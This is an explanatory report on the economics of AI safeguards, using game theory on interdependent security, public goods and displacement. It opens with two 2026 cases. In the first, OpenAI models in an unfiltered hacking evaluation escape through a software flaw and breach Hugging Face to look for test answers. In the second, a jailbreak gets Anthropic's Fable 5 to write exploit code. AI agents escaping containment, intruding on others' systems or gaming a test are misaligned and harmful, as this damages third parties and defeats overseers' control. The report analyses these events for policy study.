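# Sharing the cost of AI safeguards when one developer's protections affect others

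## Why one developer's safeguards matter to another

AI developers spend money on safeguards, the measures that keep a model from helping criminals, being stolen or doing damage on its own. Examples include training a model to refuse requests for ransomware and testing it in a sealed environment. Each developer largely sets its own safeguards budget. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management initiatives were still voluntary. But a weak safeguard at one firm can cost another firm money and so, less obviously, can a strong one. Economists call this interdependent security, meaning that each party's risk depends on the protection the others choose as well as on its own. Two cases occurred in the summer of 2026.

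### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish models and datasets. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, the company reported that a swarm of AI agents had broken into part of its production systems over a weekend and reached internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had carried out the intrusion into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that guard its public products. The models had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software and then went on to Hugging Face, where they looked for the answers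 to the test.

OpenAI already had safeguards that might have stopped the breach. According to OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimated that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI had improved its monitoring after the event with this behaviour in mind. OpenAI would have borne the cost of extending the monitors to these evaluations, but much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face.

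Hugging Face had to pay for repairs after the breach. It rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and went to the police. The agents had also got deep into OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI's products kept running and its customers' data were safe. OpenAI later bore some of the cost too. It paused part of its training, which it said caused significant cost and delay. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI over the breach.

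### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The second case began a month earlier with a failure that did far less visible damage. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, a model whose hacking skills Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. Fable relied largely on filters, which are separate classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs and block anything they flag as dangerous. A filter might stop a request to build a computer worm before the model answers it.

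Within days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy raised the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, then repeated it to the Treasury Secretary. He stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other developers. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called Washington, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

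On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. Fable stayed off until 1 July, nineteen days later. (A set of American organisations got Mythos back on 26 June.)

The suspension ended because the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Citing a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, DW reported that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic also agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. It is not known how much the filter influenced the decision compared with these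 promises.

Whether the jailbreak deserved all this is in dispute. Anthropic ran the reported tasks on older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. An administration official told Axios that the other models were no threat to national security because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic and the official were not quite addressing the same question, since Anthropic was describing what the jailbreak had unlocked so far and the official was describing the model behind it.

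### Four channels between developers

The Hugging Face breach is an example of direct harm, the plainest way one developer's choices affect another. Direct harm can come from a safeguard as well as from the lack of one. When Hugging Face's investigators gave commercial models records of the attack to analyze, the providers' filters could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The filters worked as intended, but Hugging Face lost time during an emergency.

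A second channel is the reuse of attacks. Someone who finds a jailbreak for one model can try it on others. A developer that fixes its own model without telling other developers therefore leaves their models exposed. Sharing the attack pattern (a description detailed enough to test against) may protect them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that other public models found the vulnerabilities without any bypass, so its comparison of models is not evidence of such reuse. Experiments are needed to measure how often a jailbreak for one model works on another.

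If several models will write the same code, a filter on one of them mostly sends a determined attacker to another. Anthropic accounts for this in its draft scale for jailbreak severity, which gives a zero to any jailbreak that adds nothing to the tools an attacker already has. The company uses the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell at that time would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. By this reasoning, the value of Fable's filter depends on what the least guarded model of similar ability will do, and Anthropic does not control that model.

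In July, after commercial filters blocked them, Hugging Face's investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on their own machines. Attackers could switch just as easily as these defenders did, though nobody has shown that any did so in June.

In the last channel, governments and customers respond to one firm's failure by making demands on all firms. Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told his staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked for this, The Information reported. The request reportedly arose from cybersecurity concerns like those behind the controls on Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Smaller firms were affected too. Greenberg Traurig's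 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to restrict access by nationality.

The jailbreak may not have caused all of that. GPT-5.6 Sol had strong hacking skills of its own, and Fortune (2026) traced Washington's worry to the abilities of both companies' models, so some restriction might have come anyway. A suspension also sends customers to competitors, which may offset a rival's losses. And some reactions are clearly useful. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach prompted Anthropic to search its own records, it found three unrelated cases of its models doing much the same.

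### Why a firm left to itself spends too little

Economists call all these effects on others spillovers, or externalities, because the party that causes them neither pays nor is paid for them. Hugging Face's repair bill was a harmful spillover, and the hint that led Anthropic to search its records was a beneficial one.

Suppose a filter costs one developer $6 million (the figures here are invented). It saves that developer $4 million in avoided harm and saves a second developer another $4 million.

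- For the firm that pays: 4 − 6 = −2
- For the two firms together: 4 + 4 − 6 = +2

The firm declines the filter, though the two firms together would be better off with it. The same reasoning applies to how much a firm spends on safeguards. A firm stops spending when one more dollar would earn or save it less than a dollar, even if that dollar would still save two dollars across the industry.

Now give the second developer the same choice, with the same costs and benefits.

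| | B builds a filter | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds a filter** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 2, B gains 4 |
| **A does not** | A gains 4, B loses 2 | neither gains or loses |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 2 if it doesn't build, and the same is true for B, so neither builds. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. A Nash equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Here, both firms would prefer the outcome in the top left corner, but neither can reach it alone.

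A developer tends to spend too little on safeguards that also protect others, but it can spend too much on safeguards that shift attacks onto them. If a filter costs 6, saves its owner 8, and pushes attackers onto a neighbour who loses 3, the owner gains 2 and builds it, even though the two firms together lose 1. Underspending also shrinks when a developer bears more of the costs its breaches cause. If it expects a lawsuit or a halt to its training after a breach, it has a private reason to prevent one, and the gap between its own gain and the joint gain narrows by the amount it expects to lose.

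Some safeguards produce benefits that are non-excludable, meaning that they reach people who do not pay for them. If fewer AI accidents make legislators less anxious, every developer benefits, including any that did nothing to prevent accidents. A public good is non-excludable, and one party's use of it also leaves no less for others. For example, OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in third-party software, and OpenAI reported it to the vendor. Once a patch is freely available, every firm that installs it is safer, whether or not it helped find the flaw, and one firm's installation does not prevent another's. An attack pattern shared only among the members of a club can also serve any number of firms at once, but the club can exclude firms that do not contribute. This gives it leverage over them that the provider of a public good lacks.

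### Harm to other developers and harm to the public

In both calculations the second party was another developer, but most of the people a failed safeguard could hurt do not build models. Security experts who spoke to Fortune about the Hugging Face breach suggested that the next victim could be a bank or a hospital. Lutnick's stated reason for the controls on Fable was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to a letter that Reuters saw and the Miami Herald reported.

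A scheme can divide costs perfectly between developers and still leave the public no better off. For example, a more expensive safeguard might cost 12 and save its owner 4, a second developer 4 and the public 10.

- For the two developers together: 4 + 4 − 12 = −4
- For everybody: 4 + 4 + 10 − 12 = +6

Two developers who honestly shared every cost and benefit would still turn down a safeguard that cost them more than it benefited them, even if it protected other people. The same caution applies to the jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. An agreed scale could benefit developers by sparing them another abrupt suspension. Whether it also makes a hospital safer depends on where they set the severity bands and how they respond to a jailbreak in a high band.

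Three questions recur in this report. The first is whether stronger safeguards at one developer make the others safer or divert attackers to them. The second is who should pay. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, offered an unusual answer when he asked OpenAI for computing power and records of the agents' behaviour instead of damages. TechSpot reported at the time that OpenAI had not publicly agreed. The third is whether anyone can measure how much one developer's defences benefit another. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning is about as close as the summer's events come to such a measurement, and it is the company's own estimate of what its monitors would have caught.

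## The interdependent security model

In the filter example, each developer was better off by 2 if it did not build, whatever the other did. Often the choice is less clear-cut, because the value of one firm's protection depends on whether other firms are protected too. The standard example is the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in 1988. Heal and Kunreuther's *Game Theory and Interdependencies* recounts how terrorists in Malta checked the bomb onto an airline with minimal security. The bag changed planes at Frankfurt and again at Heathrow, where staff did not inspect it because they assumed that somebody in Malta had. Even if Pan Am had screened every bag it accepted from its own passengers, it could still have lost the plane.

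Kunreuther and Heal modeled this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2002), which the *Journal of Risk and Uncertainty* published in 2003. They asked whether an airline would pay to screen its bags if bags from other airlines could still destroy its planes.

### Two airlines

Airlines A and B each decide whether to buy a screening system. Four numbers describe the choice:

- c is the cost of screening, per trip.
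- L is the loss to an airline if a bomb explodes on its plane.
- p is the chance that an airline without screening accepts a bomb that explodes on its own plane.
- q is the chance that an airline without screening accepts a bomb that explodes on the other airline's plane after a transfer.

An airline that screens for bombs can still lose a plane to a bomb that came from an airline that doesn't. Harm that reaches a protected party through an unprotected one is called contagion.

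In the model, screening catches every bomb in the bags that an airline accepts from its own passengers, but none in transferred bags, because there is no time to check them. El Al was the only airline Kunreuther and Heal knew of that did check transferred bags. A second bomb on a plane adds nothing to the loss, because the first already destroys the plane. The two airlines are identical, know all four numbers, care only about their average costs and decide without talking to each other.

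Their expected costs per trip are:

| | B screens | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | A pays c, B pays c | A pays c + qL, B pays pL |
| **A does not** | A pays pL, B pays c + qL | each pays pL + (1 − p)qL |

The last cell includes the factor (1 − p) because a transferred bomb matters only if a bomb in the airline's own bags has not already destroyed the plane.

Suppose B screens. A pays c if it screens and pL if it doesn't, so it screens when

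c < pL

Now suppose B does not screen. A pays c + qL with screening and pL + (1 − p)qL without it. Taking qL from both sides, A screens when

c < pL − pqL = pL(1 − q)

This condition is harder to meet because, with probability q, a bomb from B will destroy A's plane whether or not A screens. Screening is therefore worth only 1 − q times what it would be worth to an airline on its own. An airline that meets this stricter condition will screen whether or not the other does.

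The reduction comes entirely from the assumption that a second loss adds nothing to the first. If two bombs cost an airline twice as much as one, each airline would expect to lose pL + qL when neither screened. A would face the qL whether or not it screened, so it would screen whenever c was below pL, regardless of what B did. B's failure to screen would still cost A money.

Kunreuther and Heal work an example with p = 0.2, q = 0.1, L = 1,000 and c = 185.

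| | B screens | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A screens** | A pays 185, B pays 185 | A pays 285, B pays 200 |
| **A does not** | A pays 200, B pays 285 | each pays 280 |

A saves 15 by screening if B also screens, but saves 5 by not screening if B doesn't. So there are two Nash equilibria, in which either both airlines screen or neither does, and each airline's costs are 95 higher when neither screens.

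### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

The outcome depends on the cost of screening, c. With the same p, q and L, the two thresholds are pL(1 − q) = 180 and pL = 200. Both airlines are better off if both screen than if neither does whenever c is below a third threshold, pL + (1 − p)qL = 280.

| Cost of screening | What the airlines do | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both screen | None |
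| 180 to 200 | Both screen or neither does | Coordination problem |
| 200 to 280 | Neither screens, though both would gain if both did | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 280 | Neither screens | None between the airlines, since screening costs them more than it saves |

In a coordination problem, everyone prefers the same stable outcome but may get stuck in a worse one. Each airline lacks reassurance that the other will screen. If A can convince B that it will screen, B will want to screen too, and then neither has a reason to back out. At a cost of 185, A does better on average by screening if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to screen. At a cost of 195, the threshold is 75%. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association, IATA, could have made the case to its members that they would all gain by screening. A temporary subsidy might also work, because the airlines would have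 no reason to stop screening when it ended.

A promise is worth much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by not protecting itself whatever the other does. Suppose screening costs 240. If both airlines screen, each pays 240, compared with 280 if neither does. But either airline can cut its cost to 200 by dropping screening while the other continues. Keeping both airlines screening therefore requires a penalty, a payment or an enforceable rule for as long as screening costs more than 200.

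The airlines in Kunreuther and Heal's model decide only once, so the model may understate the strength of promises. Firms that deal with each other for years can respond to a broken promise by dropping their own protection. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two AI firms in this position could keep to a safe pace without the government. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its models, from a full pause to a full race, and each may reason that if it slows down, its rival won't.

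Besides offering reassurance, a trade association can penalize airlines that don't screen. Kunreuther and Heal propose that IATA's members refuse bags transferred from those airlines. The threat of losing business could then be enough to keep an airline screening, even at a cost of 240. But some airlines were not members, as Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag noted in a 2002 policy brief also titled *Interdependent Security*. Members would have to refuse bags from those airlines too.

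The same AI safeguard can pose either a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on its cost. In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a screening system poses a coordination problem at a cost of 190 and a prisoner's dilemma at 210. Similarly, an informal agreement between AI developers to run a certain filter could hold while the filter cost less than pL, then collapse if false alarms drove away enough customers to push the cost above pL. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, instead matches problems to games by type, pairing races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt, a classic coordination problem.

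In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) say that interdependent security does not have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. That is true for only part of the range of costs. In their own example, costs from 180 to 200 create a coordination problem, but costs from 200 to 280 create a prisoner's dilemma. In general, the coordination range has width pqL and the dilemma range has width (1 − p)qL, so the rarer the disaster, the wider the dilemma range is relative to the other. If p is 0.01, it is 99 times as wide. With only two parties and a rare disaster, the cost is unlikely to fall in the coordination range, where reassurance is enough.

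### Many airlines and many computers

Now let there be n airlines. A dangerous bag that leaves one airline is equally likely to end up on any of the n − 1 others, so an airline without screening endangers each of them with probability q/(n − 1). Call X the expected loss that all the others together inflict on an airline that screens, when none of them does:

X = {1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]^(n − 1)}L

The square brackets hold the chance of escaping harm from one other airline, and the power n − 1 turns this into the chance of escaping harm from all of them. Kunreuther and Heal write X as X(n,0), where the 0 means that no other airline has screening. The earlier reasoning still applies with X in place of qL. An airline screens when everyone else does if c is below pL, and it screens when nobody else does if

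c < p(L − X)

With ten airlines and the numbers from the example, X is 95.7 and the threshold is 180.9. (The preprint gives X as 19.1, which is p times X, and in one place prints the threshold as 80.9.) X never falls below 95.2 and the threshold never rises above 181.0, however many airlines there are. The number of airlines hardly matters because each new one adds a source of bombs but also gives existing bombs another place to go.

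Contagion weakens incentives more when q is large. As q approaches 1 and the number of airlines grows, X approaches 63% of L, which leaves an airline with 37% of the incentive it would have alone. Heal and Kunreuther's 2003 paper gives the remaining incentive as 63%, but by the paper's own formula, 63% is the share the airline loses.

Identical airlines always end up making the same choice. Suppose all but one screen. Each airline that screens finds it worthwhile despite the risk from the one that doesn't. The airline that doesn't screen faces no such risk, because all the others screen, so screening is worth even more to it and it would screen too. The same argument rules out any other mixture.

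In a computer network, the harm spreads differently. A bomb destroys one plane and is gone, but a virus that infects one machine can go on to infect every other. (Kunreuther and Heal call the virus a public bad, by analogy with a public good.) Here p is the chance that an unprotected machine catches a virus from outside, and q is the chance that it catches one and passes it on. A firewall stops attacks from outside but not from the supposedly friendly machines on the same network. Since each of the n − 1 other machines now threatens this one with the full probability q,

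X = [1 − (1 − q)^(n − 1)]L

The next table shows the highest cost at which one party will protect itself when nobody else does, again with p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1,000. If everyone else has protection, that cost is 200 in every case.

| Number of parties | Airlines | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180.0 | 180.0 |
| 5 | 180.7 | 131.2 |
| 10 | 180.9 | 77.5 |
| 50 | 180.9 | 1.1 |

In a network of fifty unprotected computers, each machine is almost certain to catch something from the others, so a firewall on one of them saves its owner almost nothing. The incentive to buy one falls towards zero as the network grows. If the other forty-nine owners have firewalls, however, the same firewall is worth 200. Almost any firewall that would be worth buying for a computer outside a network therefore becomes a coordination problem in a large one.

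Apartment fires lie in between. A sprinkler may put out a small fire in its own apartment but not a large one that spreads from next door, and a fire seldom reaches the whole building. Heal's insurance agent told him that a serious fire usually destroys the floor where it starts and damages two floors above and two below. For fires, Kunreuther and Heal replace n − 1 in the computer formula with the number of apartments close enough to matter. The problem may likewise be mild in an industry with many firms if only a few of them can harm each other.

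### Vaccination

In Kunreuther and Heal's account, baggage scanners and firewalls don't stop harm that comes through a neighbour. A vaccine protects against a disease wherever it comes from, so other people's choices have the opposite effect on the incentive to protect oneself.

Heal and Kunreuther's 2003 paper models two people who can catch a disease either from the environment, with probability p, or from each other. The chance that an unvaccinated person catches the disease and gives it to the other is q. A vaccinated person pays c and faces no further risk. An unvaccinated person has an expected loss of pL if the other is vaccinated, and pL + (1 − p)qL if the other is not. With the airline numbers, the vaccine is worth 200 to a person if the other is vaccinated and 280 if the other is not.

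At a cost of 240, then, exactly one of the two people gets the vaccine and the other relies on that person's protection, whereas neither airline screens at that cost. One airline's screening makes another's more worthwhile, so economists call the two strategic complements. Vaccinations are strategic substitutes, because a person has less to gain from the vaccine when someone else gets it.

Most protection stops some of the harm that comes through others. Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012), in *Interdependent Defense Games*, add this to the model through a number α, the chance that a party's own protection fails to stop harm from a neighbour. For the airlines α is 1, and for the vaccine it is 0. If B has no protection, A now pays c + αqL with protection and pL + (1 − p)qL without it, so it protects itself when

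c < pL + (1 − p − α)qL

If α is 0.5, the threshold in the example is 230 when B has no protection and 200 when B has it. B's lack of protection therefore gives A more reason to adopt protection.

Safeguards switch from complements to substitutes when α falls below 1 − p. With p = 0.2, a safeguard that stops more than 20% of the harm from neighbours makes the airlines' coordination problem more like vaccination. With p = 0.01, stopping more than 1% is enough. The coordination problem therefore arises only when safeguards do almost nothing to stop harm from neighbours. Baggage screening met this condition because airlines did not check transferred bags.

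Research, like vaccination, creates a temptation to wait for others. Heal and Kunreuther consider firms that could each pay to work on a problem whose solution will spread to the rest. To use invented figures, suppose a solution is worth 100 to each firm and each has a 50% chance of finding it. The research is worth 50 to a firm if nobody else tries, but only 25 if another firm also tries, because half the time the other firm would have supplied the answer for free. AI safety research is similar in some ways. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) identifies spillovers and large upfront costs as reasons the market is likely to fail here.

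### What p, q and L would mean for AI developers

The model needs a different reading for each of the channels through which one AI developer's safeguards affect another.

| Channel | p, the developer's own risk | q, the risk through another developer | L, the loss | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Its own model damages its systems | Another developer's model breaks in | Repairs and lost time | Between computers and vaccination |
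| Reuse of attacks | Someone devises a jailbreak for its model | A jailbreak for another model also works on this one | The cost of the misuse to the developer | Vaccination |
| Displacement | Attackers choose its model | Another developer's protection raises p | The cost of the misuse to the developer | None of the three |
| Reactions by governments and customers | Its own failure brings restrictions | Another developer's failure brings restrictions on all | Lost sales and the cost of complying | Computers |

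Rogue agents behave more like a virus than a bomb, because they can break into one company and then go on to another. But the victim can defend itself. If Hugging Face's own security can stop even a modest share of attacks by other companies' agents, then the laxer those companies are, the more reason Hugging Face has to spend on security. Losses can also recur, since a company that has just rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials will have to do it again after the next breach. Both the victim's ability to defend itself and the potential for repeated losses point away from a coordination problem. In the July breach, the harm also ran one way, from OpenAI to Hugging Face, so even if the two had trusted each other perfectly, OpenAI would have had little reason of its own to pay for better monitoring.

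Jailbreaks also spread like viruses, since a jailbreak used on one model can still be used on another. But a filter trained on the attack pattern can stop the jailbreak no matter where someone first discovered it. For the technique that Amazon reported, Anthropic's new filter left α below about 0.01 on Anthropic's own model. Nobody knows what α is for techniques that haven't been discovered yet. If filters do work this way, developers are like people deciding whether to get vaccinated, because each has less reason to test its models thoroughly when the others do so and fewer jailbreaks circulate.

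A developer's own safeguards protect it least from a government's reaction to another developer's failure. A careful developer can still face new licensing rules because a careless one failed to contain its model, and once the rules are in place, a second failure may add little to the burden. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag describe a similar problem in a firm with two divisions. An accident at either division would bankrupt the whole firm, so employees of the careful division can lose their jobs through the other's negligence. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because of one trader in its Singapore branch. The computer column of the table is the best guide to this channel. It shows that with five developers, the most that one would spend on safeguards if the rest spent nothing falls from 200 to about 131.

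The resemblance is limited. In June the Commerce Department restricted only Anthropic. A government might also exempt firms with a good record, and safeguards would then stop part of the contagion.

A developer could do even less to protect itself from a catastrophe that hit every developer at once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that share such a hazard. In its baseline, each laboratory devotes 50% of its resources to research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one laboratory cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction if all of them made the same cut. These percentages depend on the paper's assumptions about the hazard, so they are not a forecast. As with computers, restraint by one laboratory encourages restraint by the others, but one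 laboratory acting alone achieves much less than a common rule would.

In all of these cases, L includes only the developer's own loss, not harm to the public. If p is 0.2, a developer that stands to lose 1,000 will pay at most 200 for protection, even if the public would lose another 4,000. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this as one reason to expect underinvestment, but notes that evidence on the question is scarce.

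### Imperfect safeguards, deliberate attackers and unequal firms

Screening completely removes an airline's own risk in the model, but no AI safeguard does this for a developer. Kearns and Ortiz, in *Algorithms for Interdependent Security Games*, also assume perfect protection and say that relaxing the assumption has no qualitative effect. The kinds of problem stay the same, but their sizes change. Suppose screening catches only half of the bombs an airline accepts, so that p falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and q from 0.1 to 0.05. An airline will now pay up to 90 to screen if the other doesn't and up to 95 if it does, and both are better off screening if the cost is below 135. The range of costs that creates a coordination problem shrinks from 20 to 5, while the range that creates a prisoner's dilemma shrinks only from 80 to 40. Weak safeguards therefore make it less likely that reassurance alone will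 be enough. Developers can also choose how strict to make a filter, whereas Kunreuther and Heal's airlines can only choose whether to screen.

The model also treats p as fixed, like the chance of a storm, although terrorists and criminals choose their targets. Heal and Kunreuther's 2003 paper accounts for this by letting the risk to an unprotected airline rise as more of the others protect themselves. The basic results still hold, and airlines become more willing to screen because none wants to be the easiest target.

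Chan and colleagues go further and treat the attacker as a player who picks at most one target and wants to do as much damage as possible for the effort. One advantage is that the chance of an attack can be calculated from the model instead of estimated from a few rare events. But if the attacker and the defenders choose at the same time, universal protection is no longer stable. When every target is secure, the attacker has no reason to attack, so each defender could save money by dropping its protection.

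The result changes if the attacker can see firms' protections before choosing a target. A firm that drops its protection then becomes the target, so each firm keeps its protection as long as this costs less than the expected loss from a direct attack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which applies Kunreuther and Heal's spillover to AI agents in finance, considers it natural for the attacker to move second, since firms design their systems before attackers study them. This order seems right for jailbreaks too, because anyone can probably test several public models before settling on one. It fits internal safeguards less well, because an outsider cannot easily see whether a developer monitors its models during tests, so a developer that skips the monitoring may not attract more attacks.

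Firms that differ need not all make the same choice. If screening costs one airline 170 and the other 210, and the rest of the example is unchanged, the first screens and the second doesn't, regardless of what each expects the other to do. Kearns and Ortiz simulated a more realistic case with 122 airlines. They used 35,362 flight reservations from a single day in August 2002 to estimate how often passengers, and so presumably their bags, changed between airlines. Each simulated airline then adjusted its spending step by step until it settled. The smallest airlines all ended up investing fully in screening, the dozen or so largest invested nothing, and those in between did one or the other.

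The largest airlines stopped screening because they received so many transferred bags. Kearns and Ortiz set p at 0.01 and the cost of screening at 0.009 of the loss, so screening was worth the cost only for an airline whose combined risk from all other airlines was below 10%. They chose both values for illustration and used them for every airline.

Large AI developers may be more exposed to other firms' failures, as the busiest airlines were, but protection may also cost them less relative to what they stand to lose, so the largest will not necessarily be the most careless. A developer with a hundred times the revenue of a small rival could lose a hundred times as much in a suspension, while training a good filter might cost it only ten times as much. Its ratio of cost to loss would then be a tenth of its rival's, and it might protect itself even if nobody else did.

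## When protection helps others and when it burdens them

In Kunreuther and Heal's model, a careful airline can still lose a plane because another airline was careless. Other defences combine differently. If ten developers each report the attacks they see, the tenth report adds to the first nine. If one developer builds a good filter and gives it away, the others don't need to build their own. How these efforts combine affects which developers contribute and which wait for others to do so.

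### Three ways that efforts combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three cases in 1983. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied them to computer systems and explained them with a city behind walls:

- **Total effort:** the sum counts. The city has one wall, and its strength depends on all the work that all the builders put in.
- **Weakest link:** the smallest effort counts. Each builder raises one stretch of the wall, and the enemy climbs the lowest.
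- **Best shot:** the largest effort counts. The city has several walls, and only the highest matters.

Suppose two developers, A and B, depend on the same defence. In this invented example, A loses $16 million if the defence fails and B loses $9 million. Each unit of effort costs $1 million, and x units make the defence work with probability x/(x + 1). One unit gives a 50% chance, two give 67%, three give 75% and four give 80%.

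Acting alone, A would buy three units, because a fourth would be worth only $0.8 million to it. B would stop at two, because a third would be worth $0.75 million to it.

| | What they do if each decides alone | Chance that the defence works | Best for the two together | Chance that the defence works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A does 3, B does 0 | 75% | 4 between them | 80% |
| Weakest link | Both do 0, both do 1 or both do 2 | 0%, 50% or 67% | 3 each | 75% |
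| Best shot | A does 3 and B does 0, or B does 2 and A does 0 | 75% or 67% | One does 4 | 80% |

When protection depends on total effort, B free-rides on A, because A's three units are already more than B would have bought for itself. Varian shows that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, even if another party could do it for less. If B could do each unit for $800,000, A would still do everything, because A's stake is much larger.

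Pooled attack reports are roughly a total-effort defence, because every report adds to the same stock of examples. Social media companies already run similar pools of hashes, digital fingerprints that let one platform recognize a file that another has identified. One database of terrorist material held over 2.3 million hashes in early 2024, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). Sharing hashes works best when the same material keeps coming back. For scams and hate speech, which change constantly, platforms mostly rely on their own classifiers.

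Varian's result implies that only one developer would report attacks, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do. One likely reason is that their reports cover different users. A developer can't free-ride on another's reports if the other company never sees the people attacking it. In its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI welcomed the other two companies' reports because they gave a fuller picture of malicious use. The publicity from reporting may also partly make up for the effort.

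When protection depends on the weakest link, a developer can't free-ride, because doing less lowers its own protection too. But effort beyond the other developer's level is wasted. If B stops at two units, A's third adds no protection, and if B does nothing, A may as well do nothing. Varian considers two units each the likely outcome, since both developers prefer it to the lower levels. If the developers were identical, this would also be the best outcome for the pair, and they would only need to trust each other to reach it. When they differ, the one with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level for everybody. If a third developer joins that stands to lose only $4 million, it will stop at one unit, and the best weakest-link outcome will drop from 67% to 50%, while the total-effort outcome stays at 75%.

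Preventing misuse of a dangerous capability that several models share is a weakest-link problem. If five models can write the same malware equally well, an attacker needs only the one with the worst safeguards, so stricter filters on the other four achieve little. The developer of the least protected model may also have the least to lose.

A filter that one developer builds and releases to all comes closest to best shot, provided that it works on other developers' models and that attackers don't learn too much by studying it. Once a good filter is free, a second one of the same quality adds nothing, so one developer pays and the rest free-ride. Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with A doing the work. But in the example, B could also end up building a two-unit filter that A then uses. A would gain $10.7 million from using B's filter for free, but only $9 million after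 costs from building a better one. Under total effort, A would add a third unit to B's two, but under best shot it would have to pay for all three itself, so both developers use the worse filter.

The order in which the parties commit can have the same effect. If their efforts are added together but A can commit to doing nothing before B decides, B will contribute two units of effort and the chance of success will drop from 75% to 67%. Varian advises having the party with the lower ratio of benefit to cost move first, so an organizer of a shared defence might ask B to declare its contribution before A does.

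### Hidden and visible protection

So far, both developers have faced the same threat and wanted the defence to work. But attackers can choose whom to attack, so one developer's protection may send them to another. This is called displacement, and economists have measured it best for car theft.

Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, supposes that a thief steals a car when

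(1 − P)B − PJ ≥ C

Here B is what a buyer will pay for the car, P is the chance that the police catch the thief or recover the car before the sale, J is the cost to the thief of going to jail, and C is the cost of the theft. An anti-theft device raises P. If thieves can see which cars have the device, they avoid those cars and may take others. If they can't tell, they have to treat every car as slightly riskier to steal.

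LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the police activate after the owner reports a theft. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it is there, so thieves are no less likely to take that particular car. Any fall in thefts is therefore a spillover, which Ayres and Levitt (1998) set out to measure in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*. They used data from 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame course slides. LoJack entered the country market by market, starting with Massachusetts in 1986, so Ayres and Levitt could look for changes in theft as it arrived.

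NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) summarizes a study which estimated that every three LoJack devices in central cities prevented one car theft a year. It reports that after LoJack arrived, the theft rate fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles. Some of this decline probably had other causes, because cities with LoJack had more car theft than average to begin with, and theft may have been due to fall in some of them anyway.

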